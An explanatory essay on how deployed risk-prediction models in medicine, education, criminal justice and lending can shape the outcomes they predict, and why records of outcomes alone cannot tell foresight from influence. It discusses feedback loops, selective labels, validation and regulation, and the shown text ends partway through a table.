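# Accurate or self-fulfilling? Telling the two apart in deployed AI risk prediction

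## How a prediction about a person can change the outcome

Hospitals, courts, schools and lenders use software to estimate how likely a person is to die, reoffend, drop out or default on a loan. Staff use the estimate to decide how to treat the person, and their decision can change the outcome. For example, if the software predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold a treatment that could have saved the patient, and the death that follows makes the prediction look correct.

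*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented case. A stem-cell transplant patient develops severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, because the treatment takes a lot of staff and equipment and carries a real risk of complications. The patient goes without ECMO and dies. Doctors do use some scores to withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Manchester score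 for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare such patients treatment that would probably be futile.

### Basic terms

Suppose 100 patients like this one arrive, 30% survive with ECMO and 5% without it, and doctors who had no scores would give ECMO to 60 of them. Without the scores, 18 of the 60 patients on ECMO and 2 of the other 40 would survive, for a total of 20. The table uses these made-up figures where possible.

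| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A number a system gives a person for the chance of a stated outcome | 91% for death, which is the same as 9% for survival |
| Threshold | The cut-off that turns a score into "high" or "low" risk | Above 90% risk of death counts as high |
| Policy | The rule, written or habitual, by which scores lead to actions | No ECMO for anyone above 90% |
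| Discrimination (AUC) | The chance that a person who has the outcome received a higher score than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | In 80 of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who lived, the patient who died had the higher score: AUC 0.80 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated and observed rates | Of 200 people with a score of 30%, about 60 have the outcome |
| Counterfactual outcome | What would have happened to the same person under a different action or score | With no ECMO, 5 of the 100 live; had all of them received it, 30 would have |
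| Foresight | How well scores match the outcomes that would have occurred had nobody seen or used the scores | The scores imply 9 survivors; without the scores there would have been 20, a gap of 11 |
| Steering | Improving a prediction's measured success by changing the outcome instead of by knowing more | The policy leaves 5 survivors, so the gap shrinks from 11 to 4 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues write a threshold policy as a function π(x), which equals 1 (treat) when the predicted chance f(x) exceeds a threshold λ and 0 (do not treat) otherwise. They write Y₁ for a person's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it, but doctors see only one of these for each person.

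The benchmark for foresight is instead ordinary practice without the scores, in which some patients would have received ECMO and others would not. A score can have excellent foresight and still be a poor guide to whom to treat, because a patient with a 9% chance under ordinary practice might have a much better chance on ECMO. To observe ordinary practice directly, researchers need a hidden-score group, made up of randomly chosen people whom the system scores but whose scores nobody sees or uses.

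### Three routes from score to outcome

*Performativity* is computer scientists' term for a prediction's causal influence on the outcome or data it is about. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, the term covers both predictions that come true because of their own influence and predictions that fail because of it. A prediction can have this influence by affecting the people who make decisions, the scored person, or how the outcome is recorded.

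The most familiar way a prediction can change an outcome is through decision-makers. A doctor or loan officer sees a system's score, or software automatically applies a threshold to it. The person then gets different treatment, which changes their chance of the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because a model predicts default. The higher payments strain the applicant's budget and can cause the default.

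*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the early steps of this route in a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. An algorithm flagged patients whose risk of dying within six months was 10% or more. Their doctors received weekly lists of upcoming appointments with flagged patients, reminder texts on the day, and emails comparing how often they and their colleagues discussed illness and priorities with patients. The share of appointments with flagged patients that included such a conversation rose from 3.4% before the programme reached a clinic to 13.5% afterwards. Among all patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Among flagged patients alone, the fall was smaller, from 8.3% to 7.2%, and not statistically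 significant. Conversations also became more common with patients whom the algorithm had not flagged, so the emails probably contributed to the increase. The trial is good evidence that a score combined with prompts changes care, but it did not compare how long patients lived.

A prediction based on no knowledge of a person can also change the outcome by influencing decision-makers. In an experiment published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers the names of pupils whom a test had supposedly identified as about to make remarkable progress. The researchers had actually picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children showed larger gains in measured IQ than their classmates. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses this experiment as its standard example. The proposed explanation is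 that teachers treated the named children differently, in manner, assignments or feedback.

The scored person may react too. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a student who is so convinced of failing that they worry instead of studying, and then do badly in the exam. Placebo and nocebo effects work in a similar way; in a nocebo effect, a patient gets worse because they expect to. Other reactions are strategic. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that a hospital patient who knows that a high readmission score brings extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge. Loan applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit a credit model. Such reactions do not always change the outcome. Paying off a debt probably lowers an applicant's real risk of default, but moving the debt into a relative's name changes only the data behind the score.

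A score can also change what people look for and write down. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark an average essay generously, so the pupil fulfils the prediction without having learned anything more. King and Mertens call this interpretive sensitivity, and distinguish it from substantive sensitivity, where the pupil improves. How much interpretation can affect the outcome depends on the wording of the prediction. It can have very little effect on a forecast that a pupil will get at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but a large effect on crime prediction, because the recorded outcome is usually an arrest or a police report. If two people each commit one offence, and police have a 60% chance of detecting it in the person they watch closely and a 20% chance in the other, the closely watched person is three times as likely to be recorded as a reoffender.

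Any of these influences can feed back into the system when its developers retrain it on outcomes it has affected. In the ECMO example, transplant patients go without the machine from 2020 to 2025, their survival falls, and the retrained model puts the next such patient's chance of survival at 0%. King and Mertens call this an outcome feedback loop. They distinguish it from a credibility feedback loop, in which the model stays the same but its users trust it more each time a prediction comes true. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in using AI to judge when treatment is futile. Once doctors declare treatment futile and withdraw it, recorded mortality for that illness rises, and those deaths become training data.

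### Self-defeating predictions, and self-fulfilling ones that do good

A prediction is self-fulfilling if using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if using it makes that outcome less likely. Merton called the second kind a "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote, but in medicine it is usually the aim, because doctors want warning of a bad outcome so they can prevent it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a person who tests positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and has both breasts removed to lower that risk.

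When staff act on a warning and prevent the harm, an accurate model can look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, 40 of them would have had the drop without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records will show 20 cases, so the model will seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. There is some evidence that alerts change outcomes on real wards. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically call an emergency team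 to a patient whose condition is getting worse. Fewer inpatients died with the alerts in place, but this was an association, and other changes in care might explain part of it.

Self-fulfilment can be welcome. If a patient gets a low risk score, receives good care partly for that reason and recovers, the care helped the prediction come true and the patient is better off. The effect on patients depends on the care they would have received otherwise. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 50% to 70% in patients with a good outlook and from 10% to 30% in an equally large group with a poor one. A hospital uses a score to treat only the good-outlook group, so survival is 70% in that group and 10% in the other. If the hospital used to treat nobody, the policy saves 20 of every 100 patients with a good outlook. If it used to treat everybody, 20 more of every 100 patients with a poor outlook die.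 The AUC rises either way, from 0.74 to 0.81 in the first case and from 0.70 to 0.81 in the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues count a model as self-fulfilling when its AUC stays level or rises after deployment. They write that such a model may be harmful or beneficial, depending on the earlier policy and on whether the predicted outcome is a good one.

### From a false belief to four conditions

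The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". In his parable, set in 1932, a sound bank fails in two days because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. His main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions as supposed strikebreakers. Many of those workers, shut out of other jobs, then accepted work from employers facing strikes, and the unionists took this as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error" because believers can cite real events as evidence that they were right. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2009) records that other writers later rediscovered the idea under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

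In the parable, the starting belief is easy to identify as false because Merton tells the reader that the bank was solvent. It is much harder to tell whether a risk score is false. One death does not show that a 9% chance of survival was wrong, and nobody can check whether a patient who died without ECMO would have lived with it. King and Mertens therefore do not require the prediction to be false to begin with. They count a prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy if it comes true because of how a person or an automated process used it, even if nobody announced it.

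The account has four conditions: credibility, employment, employment sensitivity and realization. Credibility means that someone believes the prediction can be relied on, though their reasons may have little to do with evidence. Staff may defer to an expert, follow colleagues, or accept a number because it is on the monitor and the procedure requires one.

Employment means that someone uses the prediction, which does not necessarily follow from believing it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer, first alone and then with an estimate from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of survival forecasts that fell close to a benchmark index rose by 21 percentage points, from 55%. Since the researchers had centred the algorithm's estimates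 on that same index, the gain largely measures how far the doctors moved towards those estimates. Yet their recommendations for palliative care and for planning end-of-life care changed by about one point. Uptake can be higher on real wards. *Recognising dying* describes the Palliative Connect study, in which a mortality model prompted palliative care consultations for hospital patients. Consultations rose by 74%, though the medical teams accepted only 57% of those the model triggered.

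Employment sensitivity means that using the prediction can affect the thing predicted. This condition sometimes fails unexpectedly, as when doctors remove a ventilator from a coma patient they expect to die and the patient goes on breathing. Realization means that the outcome occurs because of how people used the prediction. King and Mertens exclude, for example, a case where a teacher is biased in a pupil's favour, but the pupil's work is so good that any teacher would give it top marks. The teacher would have marked the pupil up if necessary, but the bias didn't affect the mark.

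### Changing the outcome, or only how it comes about

Mertens describes two hypothetical coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests predict a poor outcome for both, doctors withdraw life support, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have survived without severe disability. Mertens calls Blake's prediction *transformative*, because it changed the outcome, and Avery's *operative*, because it changed only how the outcome came about. Only Avery's prediction was right about what would have happened without it.

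Merton's definition covers only Blake's case, as does defining a self-fulfilling prediction as one whose use makes the outcome more likely. Mertens insists that Avery's case counts too. She argues that a blow that kills a boxer whose heart was about to fail is still the cause of his death. Her argument is most convincing where doctors directly cause the death by withdrawing support. Where they withhold a treatment that would not have worked, as may be true of the ECMO patient, the illness runs the same course with or without the prediction, and it is doubtful that the prediction caused anything. Whether a prediction changes the outcome also depends on how the outcome is defined. If Avery would have lived another three weeks on life support, withdrawing it made a forecast of death within seven days come true, but a forecast of death within six months would have come true anyway.

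People disagree about how many real cases are like Blake's. A commentary on sepsis, *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, suggests that what critics call a self-fulfilling prophecy may sometimes be a doctor correctly recognising that a patient is dying. This is plausible, and it would make many of the disputed deaths operative. But these deaths are hard to count, because Avery's and Blake's charts both record just a poor prognosis, the withdrawal of life support, and death.

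## Why outcome records alone cannot separate foresight from influence

Avery's and Blake's charts look the same, and collecting thousands of such charts does not help tell the two cases apart. A hospital, court or school can keep complete records of its scores and outcomes and still not know whether the scores only predicted the outcomes or helped cause them.

### Two worlds with the same records

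Suppose a school district uses software to score 1,000 pupils on their risk of dropping out. The software gives 200 pupils a high score, meaning a 60% risk, and 800 pupils a low score, meaning a 10% risk. By the end of the year, 120 of the pupils with high scores and 80 of those with low scores have dropped out.

In world A, the scores had no effect. The 200 pupils with high scores had a 60% risk all along, and the other 800 had a 10% risk. In world B, every pupil started with a 20% risk and the software assigned scores at random. The schools then moved the 200 pupils with high scores into a weaker programme, which raised their risk to 60%. They used the money this saved to tutor the other 800, which cut their risk to 10%.

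| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the scores (high-score pupils / low-score pupils) | 60% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Risk with the scores in use | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% |
| Dropouts before the scores came in | 200 | 200 |
| Dropouts afterwards | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity (share of dropouts who had a high score) | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity (share of other pupils who had a low score) | 90% | 90% |
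| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Calibration | Exact | Exact |
| AUC if nobody had used the scores | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one dropout and one pupil who stayed, in which the dropout has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The dropout has the high score and the other pupil has the low one in 54% of pairs (0.6 × 0.9), and both have the same score in another 42%, so the AUC is 54% + 21% = 75%. The total number of dropouts does not separate foresight from influence either, because in world B the schools cause 80 extra dropouts among pupils with high scores and prevent 80 among the rest.

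No other measure of accuracy would tell the two worlds apart, because each is calculated from the 1,000 pairs of scores and outcomes, which are identical in both worlds. Adding more pupils would make the figures more precise but would not make the worlds easier to distinguish.

The bottom row of the table is different because it depends on what would have happened without the scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use this comparison to split a model's error into two parts:

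error in use = error under the old conditions + change in error caused by using the model

A developer can reduce the total error by predicting existing conditions better, called learning, or by influencing outcomes, called steering. Suppose error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with a dropout counted as 1 and any other pupil as 0. The error in use is 0.12 in both worlds. In world A, the error would also be 0.12 if the predictions had no influence. In world B, it would be 0.20 without influence, and the schools' response to the scores lowers it by 0.08. The best possible forecast in world B without influence would be 20% for everyone, with an error of 0.16. The random scores have a lower error than this only because the schools acted on them.

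Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. The district's records would also be the same if the original risks had been 40% and 15%. The scores would then have had some foresight (an AUC of about 0.63), and influence would have supplied the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example of such a mixture. A hospital decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients most likely to live another six months. Its model, trained on old records, correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Their survival gets worse, which widens the gap that already existed between them and the other patients.

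### Why it is not enough to know more about each person

Most real software calculates a person's score from their features, meaning the facts it takes as input, so people with the same features always get the same score. This rules out measuring the score's influence by comparing people who have the same features but different scores. The comparison would work in world B, where the software hands out scores at random. There, if two groups of pupils had the same grades, attendance and family circumstances but different scores, a difference in their dropout rates would reveal the score's influence.

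Suppose the district has ten neighbourhoods with 100 pupils each, and the software gives a high score to every pupil from two of them. The records show that 60% of pupils drop out in those two neighbourhoods and 10% in the other eight. The neighbourhoods may always have differed this much, or the schools' reaction to the scores may have created the whole difference. To find out, researchers would need pupils from the two neighbourhoods who had low scores, but every pupil there had a high score.

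Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. They study E[Y | X = x, do(S = s)], the average outcome Y for people with features x if somebody set their score to s, regardless of what the software would have given them. They show that if the features completely determine the score, and the score affects the outcome, even unlimited records of features, scores and outcomes do not determine this quantity.

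Outcome records alone cannot separate foresight from influence because a rival explanation always fits them equally well. Suppose the software uses one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and reports x as the score. A person's risk could be ½x + ½(score), or it could be x, with no role for the score. Both formulas give the same risk for everyone in the records, because everyone's score equals x. They differ only for people whose score is not x, and the records contain no such people. For someone with x = 0.8 and a score of 0.2, the risk would be 50% if the score matters and 80% if it does not. Statisticians call the absence of such cases a lack of overlap.

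Retraining the model would not reveal the problem. A new model trained on the neighbourhood records would again predict 60% and 10%, and if the schools reacted as before, the outcomes would again match the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable when it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, and they compare this to an echo chamber.

The influence of scores on outcomes can show up as prediction error when an organisation changes its scoring system. Suppose each rise of one percentage point in a person's score raises their risk by half a point. A bank trains a model on features and outcomes collected under its old scoring system, then introduces a new system whose scores differ from the old ones by 40 points. The model's average squared error rises by 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04, which the bank could easily mistake for the effect of a change in its customers. Mendler-Dünner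 and colleagues show that this extra error grows with both the strength of the influence and the distance between the two systems' scores.

### When records do reveal the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which researchers can recover the effect of a score from records. All three require the organisation to store each person's score, features and outcome, but few datasets include the scores.

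The effect of scores is easiest to estimate when the scores are partly random. Some developers add random noise to protect privacy, for example, so similar people end up with different scores. Researchers can then estimate the effect of any score that a given kind of person had some chance of receiving. If the noise never moves a score by more than 5 points, they cannot use the records to estimate the effect of moving it by 30. In lending, random scores would mean setting people's interest rates partly by lot, and researchers note that regulation currently prevents this. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) applies the same idea in a test for use before a model exists. Researchers assign predictions to cases at random while collecting data and check whether the outcomes differ.

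Cut-offs can also reveal a prediction's effect on the outcome. Suppose the software labels pupils "high risk" if they have missed more than 20 days of school. Pupils who missed 20 days and pupils who missed 21 are nearly alike, but only those who missed 21 get the label. If the dropout rate jumps from 15% to 50% between the two groups, the label or the schools' reaction to it is probably responsible. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly around the cut-off, and it measures the effect only for people close to it. To extend the result to everybody, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the label changes the outcome by the same amount for every kind of person.

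Their third situation arises when the scoring model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose a pupil's risk rises in a straight line with each missed day, but the software's score follows a curve. If the dropout rates also follow a curve, the score must have caused the bend. The authors think this situation is common, because modern models are often more complex than they need to be. But researchers have to assume that the real relationship is simple, and they cannot check this against records in which the score has already affected the outcomes.

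One experiment tested these ideas on US census data, using simulated effects of predictions on people's incomes. When the score was a straight-line function of the features, a model trained on features, scores and outcomes wrongly attributed the whole pattern to the score. It then predicted outcomes under a new scoring system less well than a model that ignored the scores. Adding noise to the score, making it a curved function of the features, or rounding it into categories each solved the problem. The simulation was designed to meet the method's conditions, so it is good evidence that the method works when those conditions hold, but no evidence that they hold in actual schools or banks.

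The method also assumes that a score affects only the outcome of the person it describes and leaves everyone's features unchanged. Features do change when loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a credit model. In World B, a pupil's score also affects other pupils' outcomes, because the money taken from pupils with high scores pays for tutoring the rest.

### Who was right when a system and a professional disagreed?

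When a system and a professional disagree, somebody has to act on one of the two opinions, and the records show only what happened after that action. Counting how often each was right is therefore not a reliable way to test whether the system has better judgement.

Suppose a system predicts that 100 patients will die, but their doctor believes they would survive with an aggressive treatment. In fact, 60 would survive with it and 10 without it. If the hospital follows the system and withholds the treatment, 90 patients die, so the system is scored right 90 times and the doctor 10 times. If the hospital follows the doctor, 60 patients survive, so the doctor is scored right 60 times and the system 40 times. The patients and the two opinions are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because the hospital acted on a different opinion. When the hospital withholds treatment, this scoring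 counts the 90 deaths as the doctor's mistakes, even though the doctor's opinion was about what would happen with treatment and was never tested.

The power to act can also make good judgement look bad. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and a nurse disagrees. If staff follow the system and prevent most of the cases, the records will make the nurse look more accurate. Whether influence makes a predictor look better or worse depends on whether its predictions are self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) analyses a similar situation, in which an adviser proposes alternatives to a decision-maker's choices. It concludes that judging the quality of decisions is difficult, and sometimes impossible, when nobody can see what the alternatives would have led to.

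This problem is especially serious for coma patients like Avery and Blake. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. Whether doctors observe a recovery depends on the same judgements about the patient's prospects that the model is supposed to support. It may also depend on things doctors notice at the bedside but do not record, which makes it hard to justify any estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

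### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the hospital examples, every patient has a recorded outcome, though only for the treatment they received. In other settings, some people have no relevant outcome at all. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Labels are the recorded outcomes that developers use to train and test a model, and they are selective when they exist only for some decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. In child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observable only if the agency decides to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023). The problem is common wherever organisations screen people in or out, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

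In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. When they refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment to check. People with the power to refuse therefore never see evidence of some of their mistakes. For example, a lender that turned away 1,000 people who would have repaid would find none of those mistakes in its repayment records.

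Selective labels also distort what a model learns. Suppose 100 people with little credit history apply for loans. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 30 who seem most reliable, of whom 3 default. Of the other 70, 28 would have defaulted. A model trained on the repayment records learns that such applicants have a 10% risk, although the rate for the whole group would be 31%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem. Developers want P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given a person's features, but the model learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among people whom a human decision-maker has already selected. The 10% figure would look accurate as long as the officers kept interviewing applicants. If the bank relied on the model and approved everyone, it would see about three times as many defaults as it expected.

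Researchers sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by looking at similar people who were approved. This fails if the officers noticed something in the interview but did not record it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that people of every kind have some chance of selection. If decision-makers use unrecorded information, its method gives only a range of possible answers.

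A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how wide such a range can be. The Public Safety Assessment scores arrested people for their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release without payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial, which randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge did not see it in 943 cases. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and in 89 the judge imposed cash bail on someone for whom it recommended release.

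The researchers count a decision as correct or incorrect according to what the person would do if released without payment. The court has this information for the 195 people but not for the 89. If all 89 would have offended, the system would have made 89 more errors than the judge in those cases, and if none would have, it would have made 89 fewer. From these cases alone, the difference between the system's error rate and the judge's could be anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both halves of the trial.

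Even a wide range can be enough to show whether the system or the judge makes more errors. Suppose 150 of the 195 people whom the judge released did not offend. The system would have made 150 errors in those cases and the judge 45, a difference of 105, which the system could not make up even if it were right about all 89 others. In the actual trial, following the system's recommendations alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judge's decisions did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. Because the researchers had randomised who saw the recommendation, they could also estimate exactly how much seeing it changed the judge's error rate, and they found no significant improvement. This assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, a judge told defendants about it and they changed their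 behaviour.

### What accuracy can still prove

The two-world example does not prove that any particular score is self-fulfilling, and accuracy is still informative. In a large group, a score with neither foresight nor influence would have an AUC of about 0.5, so an AUC of 0.75 shows that the score has at least one of the two.

Knowing how strong the influence could be also helps. World B assumes a school programme that triples the risk of dropping out, and few programmes are that harmful. Suppose the district has good reason to think that nothing its schools do could change the dropout rate by more than 5 percentage points, either for pupils with high scores or for the others. Then, without any influence from the score, at least 55% of the pupils with high scores would still have dropped out, and at most 15% of the others. The AUC would have been at least 0.68, so most of the score's apparent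 accuracy would be foresight.

Extra information can distinguish world A from world B. Researchers can check the scores against outcomes in a group whose scores were hidden, or compare the results of strict and lenient judges, as Lakkaraju and colleagues propose. They can also run the software on records from before anyone used it. In world A, 60% of the earlier pupils given a high score would have dropped out, compared with 10% of the rest. In world B, about 20% of each group would have dropped out.

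Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple model that uses one yes-or-no feature to decide who gets a treatment. If the model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either its use did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on outcomes. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. The score in world A has this weakness, since it predicts dropouts well but does not prevent any.

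Comparisons over time can also mislead. When a model uses many features, people with the same score can differ, and harm to some may cancel out benefits to others, so the model stays calibrated even though its use changed many outcomes. Other conditions may also change when the scores are introduced. If a recession pushes more pupils to leave school for work that year, the district could blame the scores for dropouts they did not cause, or miss a benefit the scores had.

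## The case for trusting measured accuracy, and where it fails

Running the school software on records from before anyone used it would show whether the district is in world A or world B. This is a form of validation, in which developers compare a model's predictions with outcomes that played no part in building it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that prediction models are generally added to care protocols based on their accuracy in validation studies. On this view, people can trust a model if it predicts well on old records and on patients from other places, and keeps predicting well in use.

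### The argument for validation

A system cannot influence outcomes that occurred before it existed. Suppose a hospital buys a mortality model in 2026 and tests it on patients from 2023. No doctor saw the scores in 2023, so the scores caused none of the deaths. If the model ranks those patients well by risk, it can predict deaths, at least while patients and ordinary care stay much the same.

Testing the model on new patients also guards against luck. In a new sample of 100 patients who died and 100 who lived, a score with no information would have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 95% of the time, so luck would almost never produce 0.75. Testing on patients from other hospitals, known as external validation, helps catch models that have learned a local quirk. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, gives the example of skin photographs with a ruler beside the melanomas. A model can learn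 to detect the ruler, and will then fail in a clinic that photographs moles without one.

After launch, staff can keep comparing predictions with outcomes. If the patients or the equipment change and accuracy drops, the developer can update the model.

Validation also takes little effort. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, report that researchers publish thousands of medical prediction models a year, and that at least 731 studies of covid-19 models appeared in the pandemic's first twelve months. Nobody could run a trial of each one, but researchers can quickly eliminate many bad models by testing them on existing records. A model with an AUC of 0.5 on old records predicted no better than chance, and if it becomes accurate in use, its influence on outcomes is a likely reason. Many published models do not meet even this standard. Collins and colleagues cite reviews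 that found the studies were often poorly conducted and incompletely reported, and they add that no model is ever simply "validated".

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency aimed to finalise it within 12 months. In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report measures such as AUC, sensitivity and specificity, and break the results down by subgroup. It also recommends that they tell users how to monitor the device's performance when safe use depends on such monitoring. For devices that predict what will happen to a patient, the agency suggests following patients over time and analysing survival, calibration or discrimination.

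The FDA also wants some manufacturers to test a device together with its user. In medical imaging they typically run a reader study, which compares how well doctors interpret images with and without the device. This works because the radiologist's conclusion doesn't change whether there is a tumour on the scan, whereas a doctor's expectations can affect whether a patient survives. The agency lists clinical outcome studies as one possible kind of evidence, but it does not always ask for them.

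Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined two earlier sets of FDA principles and a European Medicines Agency (EMA) paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. They found that the monitoring the FDA intends seems to focus mostly on predictive performance, and that the EMA recommends monitoring only that.

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. It does not require hospitals to monitor anything. Collins and colleagues define evaluating a model as estimating its discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Decision curve analysis, one way to estimate clinical utility, weighs correct warnings against false alarms at a chosen threshold. Researchers calculate it from the same pairs of scores and outcomes as the AUC, so it could not distinguish world A from world B either.

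*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. If a system continues to learn after launch, its developers must also do what they can to stop biased outputs from feeding into its later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. That clause does not cover a model that stays fixed after launch, even if doctors use its scores to withhold treatment and patients die as a result. It is unclear whether the clause covers a model that the developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

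Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems because the EU postponed their start dates in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and the later one covers medical devices. By the timeline's October update, European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management. Developers therefore have no agreed standard yet for what counts as appropriate accuracy or an adequate remedy for a feedback loop.

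The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, which its preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, defines to include an incident or malfunction that leads to death. This requirement is unlikely to expose a self-fulfilling prediction, because few people would report a death as a malfunction if the model had predicted it.

### Old records already contain human predictions

A system cannot have influenced outcomes recorded before its launch, but people's earlier predictions did influence them. Suppose 100 coma patients have the same test result, which most doctors consider hopeless. The doctors withdraw life support from 80 of them, and all 80 die. Ten of the other 20 recover. The records show 90% mortality, and a model trained on them gives the next such patient a 90% risk of death.

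That figure is accurate for ordinary practice but a poor guide to the patient's chances if life support continues. Half of the patients who stayed on life support recovered. Doctors may have continued it for those who looked strongest, though, so the recovery rate could be lower if all patients had stayed on it.

External validation will not reveal the problem if other hospitals share the habit, because they will also record about 90% mortality. The FDA says in its draft that it can be particularly hard to notice that correct predictions come from a misleading correlation when the same hidden factor is present in both the development and validation data.

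A hospital with different practices for withdrawing life support would be a much better test. If its doctors withdrew life support from only 20 of 100 such patients, and half of the other 80 recovered, it would record 60 deaths where the model predicted 90. The FDA treats differences in medical practice between countries as a possible source of bias in training data, but here such differences would help reveal the doctors' influence, although the two hospitals' patients might also differ.

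Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups that have received worse care in the past. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them than for similar patients elsewhere. If doctors then withhold an effective treatment because the outlook is poor, the neglect continues. Although the model did not create the problem, as a defender of validation could point out, a score can spread one hospital's habit to doctors who would have decided differently.

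### A model that does harm while its AUC rises

A more basic limit of validation on old records is that it measures accuracy under the old policy, and hospitals often adopt a model to change that policy. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer.

The paper gives no survival figures, so suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model, trained on patients who all had radiotherapy, correctly predicts 60% survival for the slow group and 40% for the fast group.

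| | Old policy: treat everyone | New policy: treat only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
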